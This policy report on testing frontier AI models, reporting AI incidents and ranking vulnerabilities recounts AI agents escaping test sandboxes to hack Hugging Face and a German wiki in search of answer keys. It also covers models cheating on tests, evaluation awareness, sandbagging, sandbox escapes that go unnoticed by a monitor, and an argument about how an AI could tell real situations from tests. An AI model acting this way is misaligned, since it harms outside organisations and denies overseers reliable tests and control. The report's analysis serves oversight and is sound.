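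Testers also need a version of the model without safeguards. Developers train released models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them, so a test of the public version partly measures the safeguards. But in December 2025, MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reported that every model AISI had tested was open to jailbreaks, techniques for overriding the safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes switching off these protections as standard in cyber evaluations. A government needs both results, because a test without safeguards measures what someone who stole the model or a skilled jailbreaker could get from it, while a test with them comes closer to what an ordinary user could get.

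Some of the most capable models are not released to the public for months, if ever. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a company's internal use of a model can already pose unacceptable risks, and that merely storing it creates a risk of theft. It calls for evaluations to start earlier in development. The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument, because OpenAI's models carried it out during internal testing. An agreement that covers only models about to be released would apply too late to catch such cases.

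Computing costs are a smaller obstacle to a single test than to a whole testing programme. At the median cost of $168 a run, 300 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest range would cost about $50,000. The same number with GPT-6 Astra, at $429 a run, would cost nearly $130,000. A government can afford that, but it covers only one model on one task, and the range took five months to build. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that the pace of development and soaring computing costs were straining evaluators just as capabilities became harder to measure.

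Finally, testers have to recognise a dangerous answer, which in biology, chemistry and nuclear work can require secret information and therefore staff with security clearance. A government institute can hire them or borrow them from other agencies, which is difficult for a university or a small company. AISI had Britain's National Cyber Security Centre review the design of its hardest range. AISI also competes for ordinary technical talent. An early description of the institute mentions over 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and priority access to leading models.

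Testing helps little if the developer decides what the testers may ask. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared at a time when leading companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations. To turn that access into evidence, testers need to choose their own tasks, keep full records and be able to publish results the company dislikes.

### The latest British and American results

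AISI built the hardest range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security, and AISI deliberately did not plant a way in, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI tested only OpenAI models on it, with their cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin gives the times and costs.

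| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI found that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. It said the results supported OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models had reached "Critical", a capability threshold in the company's safety policy.

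This result is strong evidence of the models' capability but weak evidence of how often real attacks would succeed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Real defenders would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical attack. But Zero Energy follows many recommended practices that real organisations neglect, and a criminal can try hundreds of targets at $168 each.

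Once models solve AISI's hardest range every time, testers can still compare their speed and cost but can no longer measure how much further their ability extends. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

The public evidence on biology is older and thinner. After testing more than 30 frontier models, AISI concluded in December 2025 that they far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex. That comparison does not measure how much the models help a beginner. Institutes have a reason to publish less on biology than on hacking, because a detailed account of where a model helps could be useful to an attacker.

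The American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its best-known public results, now over a year old, concern the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. This was a test of safeguards, so it shows little about what DeepSeek's model could do in a cyberattack or a laboratory.

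The US government has since expanded testing but kept much of it secret. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The administration later refused to give a non-profit group key documents about the framework, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy about test tasks is sensible because developers could train their models on them, but secrecy about the framework itself is harder to justify and gives other governments little basis for relying on American results.

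### Why a good result can mislead

In the Zero Energy test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break in with the tools, instructions and time AISI gave it. Someone with better tools or more patience might have got further. No tester can try every approach, so tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. AISI has accepted this limit since its early days. CFG, a Brussels think tank, quotes it as saying that evaluations alone "are not sufficient to ensure safe and beneficial development" and that it will not designate any system as safe.

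Models also cheat, which can inflate their scores. A model that finds the answer key gets full marks without showing the skill the test was meant to measure. AISI treats the amount of cheating it detects as a lower bound because its monitor can miss cases. In one case, AISI had accidentally set up a cyber test that was impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which triggered a security alert.

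A model could do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises AISI's findings up to the end of 2025. AISI had found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but it had no evidence yet of any doing so spontaneously. In December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. An assessor can reasonably check for sandbagging without throwing out every low score.

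### When models recognise the test

Models already commonly recognise when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same research, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

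A model can consider that it may be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used tools that examine a model's internal workings and counted only cases where awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the audit found such cases in 43% of its transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of which way the awareness pushes the model, or how far. The criticism is fair, because a government cannot correct a test result for a bias of unknown size and direction.

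*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how models behave when told they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs of a task. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect held more widely, a test that models can easily recognise could understate this kind of cheating about fivefold.

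A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model suspects a simulation. This is right, because a model that wrongly decides its victims are imaginary is also dangerous outside the laboratory.

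A newer model that behaves well is harder to assess. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about why newer models did better. The reason could be improved training or better recognition of tests, and evaluators cannot tell which from a good score alone.

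A model's recognition that it is being tested weakens evidence of what it can do much less than evidence of what it will choose to do. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, whether or not it knew that the network was a simulation. Threat assessments can therefore rely considerably more on findings about ability.

If a model might recognise that it is being tested, testers can make the tests more realistic, look inside the model for signs that it has noticed, and run the same task with and without a hint that it is a test. They can also read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, but this is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor models were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without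 any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

AISI also tested how well a monitor could catch a model by watching only its actions. In the simulated sandbox with the weakest protections, Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Monitoring still helps, since the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

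*If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* raises an objection that applies to all these replies. Even without spotting a flaw in the simulation, a capable AI with hidden aims could estimate how much its situation would have cost to fake. If the answer were more than any tester would spend, it could conclude that the situation was real. The essay presents countermeasures, including restricting the AI's information and inspecting its internal workings, as worth trying but unlikely to solve the problem. The argument depends on an AI that is both strategic and patient, and AISI had no evidence of spontaneous sandbagging at the end of 2025. But better test design alone cannot remove the problem, because the opportunities that matter most, such as control of a large company's systems, are also the most expensive to imitate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) adds that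 even full access to a model's parameters and training records does not solve it.

### Testing across borders

Government institutes have tried running the same tests together. By late 2024 AISI had begun joint testing with its American counterpart, and the international network of institutes held its first joint exercise that November. In that exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. They tested its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts not in a supplied text, and its abilities in different languages.

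In the second exercise, whose results came out in 2025, the institutes tested whether two open-weight models, from Mistral and Google, would refuse harmful requests in ten languages, including Cantonese, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The automated graders also made mistakes that speakers of the languages had to correct, so an institute that relied only on the graders could have reported the wrong refusal rates.

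In mid-2025 the network moved on to testing agents, with one group of tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on hacking. The main lesson was that an agent's score depends on how many attempts it gets, how much text it may produce and which tools it has. Two institutes can therefore test the same model and report different results without either making an error. Governments need to agree on these settings before they compare results, and especially before they consider accepting each other's tests for licensing.

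In 2026 the network's most visible work was on common methods. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. At its July meeting in Seoul, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the other members compared tools and discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents. AISI had released parts of its own testing software in June. That spring and summer it also made separate agreements with Australia, on evaluation methods and research findings, and with Germany, on safe development and risk. Shared software is probably the most useful of these efforts for a country with few specialists, because they don't have to build every test themselves.

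### Who is able to test

Most states cannot seriously test a frontier model. Kenya is the only African country in the network. A country outside the network may have good computer scientists but no agreement with a developer, no specialists with security clearance and no cyber range. Even AISI depends on companies' cooperation. All the models in its published Zero Energy results came from OpenAI, so no one can yet use the range to compare companies. AISI expects to test other developers' models later.

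Open-weight models are easier for outsiders to test than closed ones. Anyone with enough computing power can test them for as long as they like, with the safeguards removed, and CAISI needed no permission from DeepSeek. But nobody can recall these models after release, so independent testers get their freest access when their findings can no longer prevent it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also warns that users can cheaply retrain the models in ways that weaken their safeguards, sometimes by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change. It calls for developers to show that a model is safe before they publish its parameters. For this to work, outside testers would need the same early access to open-weight models that AISI gets to closed ones.

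In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) made an earlier proposal to organise testing for everyone. They listed only six independent organisations that publicly evaluated frontier models for large-scale risks, including RAND and the Alignment Research Center. They thought this group was too small and not independent enough, neglected all but the most extreme risks, and faced perverse incentives. For instance, a developer that picks its own tester has a reason to pick a lenient one.

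The proposed consortium would include both developers and independent evaluators. It would decide which evaluations mattered most, delegate them to accredited testers, and help coordinate the response to a dangerous result. It would also reduce negotiation. Ten developers, ten evaluators and ten regulators would need 300 separate relationships if each had to deal with every organisation in the other two groups, compared with 30 if each dealt only with the consortium.

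The plan's weak point is that developers would be members. They would bring models and expertise, but they would also help run the body that tests their products, and the few richest companies could easily dominate it. The best part of the plan is that someone other than the developer would assign the tester, and governments could adopt that without building the rest. The existing network could keep a list of qualified testers and choose from it for each major model, with places on the team for specialists from countries that have no institute. Companies would still have to agree, or governments would have to require it.

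## Collecting and grading reports of critical incidents

Capability evaluations cover only the situations that testers think to create. Reports of critical incidents and near misses show an assessing body what happens in other situations, including whether anyone notices. In the most important reports of 2026, companies described what their own AI agents had done, sometimes months after the event and mostly without a clear legal duty to tell the public.

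### What a reporting rule has to settle

A reporting rule can cover only events that caused harm, or it can also cover near misses. Harm is easier to define, but governments usually hear about a death or a blackout anyway. Reports of near misses are more useful because they can arrive before anyone is harmed. However, somebody has to judge how close each event came to causing harm, and a company judging its own case has a reason to understate the danger.

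The OECD distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. In an incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. A hazard could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, lists 29 criteria for describing an event so that countries can compare their records. The framework is voluntary and sets no deadlines.

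Developers usually know most about an event, but a victim, a testing contractor or an outside researcher may notice it first. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI partly addresses this. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, signatories must look for incidents in the media, research papers and incident databases, and give users and third parties a clear way to report them.

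A fast report is often incomplete. OpenAI (2026) gave its first account of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and a week later it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both later found their incidents had gone further than they first reported. It is therefore sensible to require a short notice quickly and the details later. The code does roughly this, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

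Companies will also report less to an authority that can punish them. American aviation addresses this by having NASA, which cannot fine pilots, collect their confidential safety reports. Companies that report AI incidents get weaker protection. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the Commission also imposes the fines. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law and told officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on.

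Finally, someone other than the company should be able to investigate. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand information and, if that is not enough, evaluate a model itself (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). American state laws are much weaker. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) call for powers to investigate, noting that these laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

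### The definitions and deadlines compared

| Rule | Events covered | First report due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU code of practice | The same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary |
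| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| OECD framework | Incidents and hazards | None | Voluntary |
| Strategic Foresight Group proposal | Serious AI safety incidents | About 72 hours | Proposal |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on reporting these incidents, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine. Developers of frontier models can instead use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and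 a reporting template that the Commission published that November.

American state law is narrower still. Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a critical incident, with four categories, three of which require actual harm. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

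Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot tell whether an event meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, and the report is meant to start that investigation. They would instead require companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking or biology, or expose a security failure. Model theft and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. This definition is better, although companies could dispute what counts as "unexpected", and a regulator would need to publish examples.

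The Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, proposed its 72-hour rule as part of a global compact it launched in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026). Three days is enough for a first notice but not for a reliable account of a complicated incident. The length of the reporting period also matters less than when it starts. Under the code and the state laws, it starts when the developer discovers the event, so a company that monitors its tests poorly can go months without reporting anything and still meet the deadline.

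### How agents got out of their tests

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of the main case to 12 May, when one of the company's agents in training left a note for other agents on an internal software service. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they used the service as a message board and found a way online through it. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the managers who handled the later security incident did not know what it meant.

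On 4 July the agents' heavy use brought the service down. OpenAI's security team repaired it, which happened to wipe the message board, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations. By 8 July the agents were back online and had a new board. They were working on a hacking test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board. Some agents began to look for the answers in other companies' systems, and from 10 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack.

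Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, after the agents had moved on to its internal network. OpenAI connected the events the next day and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

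A separate OpenAI incident took longer to emerge. In May, thousands of its agents bypassed the restrictions on a German wiki that they had permission to read but not to edit, and posted about 18,000 messages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Outside researchers found the posts, and the story became public on 4 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

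After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a testing contractor. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the models could reach the internet.

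In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data and carried on after recognising that the system was real. Another model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, after wrongly concluding that the internet it saw was fake. The newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic treats this as tentative evidence that newer models behave better, but three uncontrolled cases are very weak support.

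| Case | Earliest event | Developer identified it | Developer told those affected | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 10 July | 20 July | 21 July | 16 July |
| OpenAI and the German wiki | May | Weeks before disclosure | Not public | 4 September |
| Anthropic and three organisations | April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. It was still trying to contact the third when it published.

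OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of its newest models. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It also extended automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning to more of its training and testing. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious runs, and promised continuous monitoring and stricter checks on contractors. It also encouraged other developers to search their records.

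Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's account and published their own report on the models' behaviour. According to Mission Local, they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Their report therefore does not explain why the warning in May had no effect, which a regulator would most want to know.

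### What the authorities did

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's AI law. The state's attorney general has since opened an investigation. OpenAI now wants a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

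OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the July incidents before going public, according to an official quoted on 31 July in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. On 1 September it announced requests for information to dozens of companies, as reported in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). On 7 September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the German wiki. It would not say when OpenAI had sent the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it arrived "without undue delay".

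On 9 October the Commission's scientific advisers held a special meeting on loss of control. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, which asked about security and how the companies monitor their models, among other things. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December the Commission still said it was assessing the replies.

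The companies have a serious legal defence. The AI Act exempts research, and its incident-reporting duty begins once a company has placed a model on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The Commission may still argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal work. If that argument fails, the EU's reporting duty will not cover the models that developers test with the fewest safeguards.

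### What a shared reporting channel would have changed

A shorter deadline would have changed little in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI went public one day after it connected its agents to the attack, well within any of the deadlines. A shared alert from the victim might not have helped much either. Hugging Face announced the attack publicly on 16 July, but OpenAI traced it to its agents through its own alarm three days later. A channel for such alerts would have needed a further rule, such as requiring developers to check their logs within a day when someone reports an attack by an unidentified agent.

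The bigger opportunity was in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. A duty to report near misses would have given OpenAI's staff a reason to escalate their observation, and other developers could then have looked for similar behaviour. There is good evidence that they would have found something, since Anthropic began searching two days after OpenAI's July disclosure and had identified all three incidents a day later. A warning in early June could have exposed at least the April events almost two months sooner.

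The channel should also accept reports from contractors. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches* reports that a faulty set-up at Irregular had let OpenAI's agents onto the internet too. A single report from Irregular could have warned both customers.

AI developers say they want a system for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes a high-level Security Council meeting on 23 September at which Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted governments to be notified of those that matter for global security. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face went further and suggested that companies be required to share the full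 records of what their agents did. Those records would be very useful to investigators, but publishing them in full would be reckless because they can contain working methods of attack.

Governments could start sharing incident reports without a new treaty. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act already lets the Commission exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. However, some American state laws restrict what a state may share about companies' internal use of models.

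### A notification test from public health

The International Health Regulations, a treaty on the international spread of disease, offer a way to decide which events to report. Governments must always notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza. For other events, a government answers four questions in Annex 2 and must notify the WHO if at least two answers are yes. It has 48 hours to assess the event and 24 more to notify. The WHO's head decides separately whether to declare an emergency.

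| Annex 2 question | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Did the event cause serious harm, or would it have done if one more safeguard had failed? |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Did the system do something its developer had not expected, or get past a safeguard the developer relied on? |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Could the same behaviour or weakness cause an event in another country? |
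| Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? | Are other governments likely to restrict the model or service? |

The answers for the Hugging Face case depend on the date, because people knew different things at different times.

| | Late May | 16 July | 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was known | OpenAI staff had seen agents using a message board and going online | An unidentified agent had broken into Hugging Face | The agents were OpenAI's and had escaped a test |
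| Serious? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unexpected? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could spread across borders? | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Restrictions likely? | No | No | Possible |
| Notify? | Depends on the third question | Yes | Yes |

In July the test gives the obvious answer, but in May, when a notification would have been most valuable, the result depends on the question about spread. A broad reading of that question would make the test almost meaningless. People in many countries use the same models, so nearly any fault could recur abroad, and nearly any unexpected event would require notification. A narrower question could be whether an agent had got outside its developer's own systems, or whether other developers probably had the same weakness. The unauthorised internet access in May would meet that standard, but an odd answer from a chatbot usually would not.

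Under this wording, the German wiki incident also requires notification because the agents behaved unexpectedly and had left OpenAI's systems, even though nobody has shown any measurable harm. The Next Web observes that EU rules set no obvious deadline for such a case. Anthropic's incidents also require notification, since neither the company nor its contractor knew that the connection was open, and the agents entered other organisations' systems.

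The question about surprise will become less useful over time. After the summer of 2026, a developer could reasonably say that an agent escaping from a test was no longer unexpected. The health rules avoid this problem for smallpox by including it in a list of diseases that must always be reported. A similar list for AI could start with the theft of a frontier model's parameters and any unauthorised entry by an agent into another organisation's systems.

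The regulations also allow the WHO to act on reports from other sources and ask the government concerned to verify them. An AI body would need the same power, because outsiders found the agents on the German wiki. But a government may not answer frankly. Governments have hidden outbreaks for fear of losing trade and tourism, and one with a leading AI company would have similar reasons to keep quiet.

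### What incident counts can hide

Few countries have a system that could supply such notifications. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, examined 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information up to 31 August. Fewer than 30% of them, or seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Others may have confidential arrangements. The sample is not representative of the world, so the figure should not be applied to the other 170 or so countries. The study also found that most of the 24 countries had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical testing, verification and accountability.

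An assessing body would work with very incomplete data. Signs of under-reporting include long gaps between an event and its discovery, countries with many users but no reports, and a register with few near misses compared with serious incidents. Under-reporting can also produce a false surge. Disclosures clustered in July and August 2026, partly because OpenAI's announcement led others to search old records. A chart by publication date would show a sudden rise that summer, although some of the events dated from April. Registers should record when an event began, when someone noticed it and when they reported it.

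Duplicates inflate the total. The OECD's public incident monitor, which relies on news stories, has two entries that cover overlapping events, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (31 July 2026) and *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (10 August 2026). The AI-written July entry also lists breaches at outside companies and then states that no direct harm had yet occurred. Duplicates usually involve the same companies and similar dates, and a shared case number would remove most of them. The body must also decide what to count, because Anthropic's disclosure could be one report, three incidents or six test runs.

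Media bias would show as a register dominated by famous companies, English-language sources and dramatic stories. A good check is to compare entries from the news with mandatory reports, which can also give a rough estimate of what both have missed. As a made-up example, suppose companies report 40 events, journalists find 30, and 12 are on both lists. If the lists are independent, the estimated total is

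40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

The two lists together contain 58 different events, so if the estimated total is about 100, about 42 are missing. But if the journalists' 30 entries describe only 20 events, the estimated total falls to about 67. The lists are also unlikely to be independent, because press coverage pushes companies to report. That makes the overlap larger than chance would produce and the estimate too low. A body that publishes such an estimate should give a range and explain how it matched the entries.

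## Assessing catastrophic vulnerabilities without spreading them

An incident report usually arrives after someone has exploited a weakness. An assessing body can prevent more harm if it learns about the weakness earlier, but a description detailed enough to guide a repair may also help an attacker. The body therefore has to judge how serious a weakness is while letting very few people know what it is. Governments faced this problem in late 2026, when AI companies found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it.

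### Weak systems and weak safeguards

Software weaknesses are mostly errors in code, and one error in a shared component can expose every product that uses it. A cryptographic weakness can lie in the mathematics, so even a flawless program is insecure. In infrastructure, the weakness is often old equipment that its owners cannot easily update. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Cyber chief* that "tech on the cheap" had left organisations exposed to AI that finds and exploits long-standing weaknesses. Biological supply chains have weak points too, such as gaps in the checks companies make before selling synthetic DNA.

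Users may also find ways round an AI system's own safeguards, monitors may miss what its agents do, and thieves may copy its parameters. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can repair the safeguards for every user at once, and only that developer needs the details. Nobody can repair every copy of a stolen or open-weight model. Replacing weak cryptography requires banks, phone makers, governments and millions of other organisations to act, and they need some reason to do so.

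Weaknesses in a model's safeguards can make weaknesses in other systems worse. If a model is good at finding software flaws, a new way around its safeguards makes every unrepaired flaw more dangerous. An assessor who ranks safeguard weaknesses and software flaws separately will miss this.

### How to rank a weakness

A sensible ranking of vulnerabilities starts with how many important systems depend on the vulnerable component and whether they have a substitute. The assessor then estimates the skill, money, computing power and access that an attacker would need. This estimate is worth making twice, with and without the best available AI models, because AI may have lowered the difficulty since the last assessment. How long a repair would take and who could do it also matter. A company with paid staff can often fix its own product in days, but volunteers maintain much of the software that others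 build on, and no one is in charge of replacing a cryptographic standard everywhere.

A technically impressive discovery can still rank low as a threat. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack, found by AI, that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic published it because no system in ordinary use was at risk. The table compares HAWK with the weaknesses that companies reported privately later that year and with a typical jailbreak.

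| | HAWK | Privately reported cryptographic weaknesses | Jailbreak of a model that its developer hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What depends on it | No systems in ordinary use | Part of the internet's security | Whatever the model could help to attack |
| Difficulty of exploitation | Low against a weaker version | Probably a very large amount of computing | Often low |
| Has AI lowered it? | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
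| Repair time | Short, since few would need to switch | Months to years | Often short, though new jailbreaks appear |
| Who can repair it | The designers | Nearly every operator | The developer |

Adding up scores for the five factors would be a mistake, because a long repair time can make a weakness urgent even if nobody can exploit it yet. Michele Mosca, a quantum computing researcher, expressed this for encrypted data as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the years until someone can break it. Some data will be at risk if

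x + y > z.

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems to new encryption by the end of 2030. Suppose an organisation switches on the last day, and its final messages under the old encryption must stay secret for ten years. If an attack becomes possible before the end of 2040, anyone who saved those messages can read them while they still need to be secret. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) believes adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. The agency also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, so organisations would have to replace it.

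The assessor must also establish that the weakness is real. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that outsiders can easily check a complete attack by running the code to see whether it recovers secret keys. A result that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to check. A machine-checked proof helps, but experts must still confirm that it proves the right statement.

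An international body could check a complete attack without learning the method by creating a new key and asking the finder to recover it. This test would fail if the full attack needed more computing power than the finder could spare. The finder could then break only smaller keys, and cryptographers would have to judge whether the same method would work on full-size ones.

### When AI finds flaws faster than people repair them

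Ranking flaws matters more for ordinary software if AI can find them much faster than people can repair them. Suppose attackers exploit one in 100 known flaws. If AI raises the number of known flaws from 10,000 to 20,000 and that share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws rises from 100 to 200.

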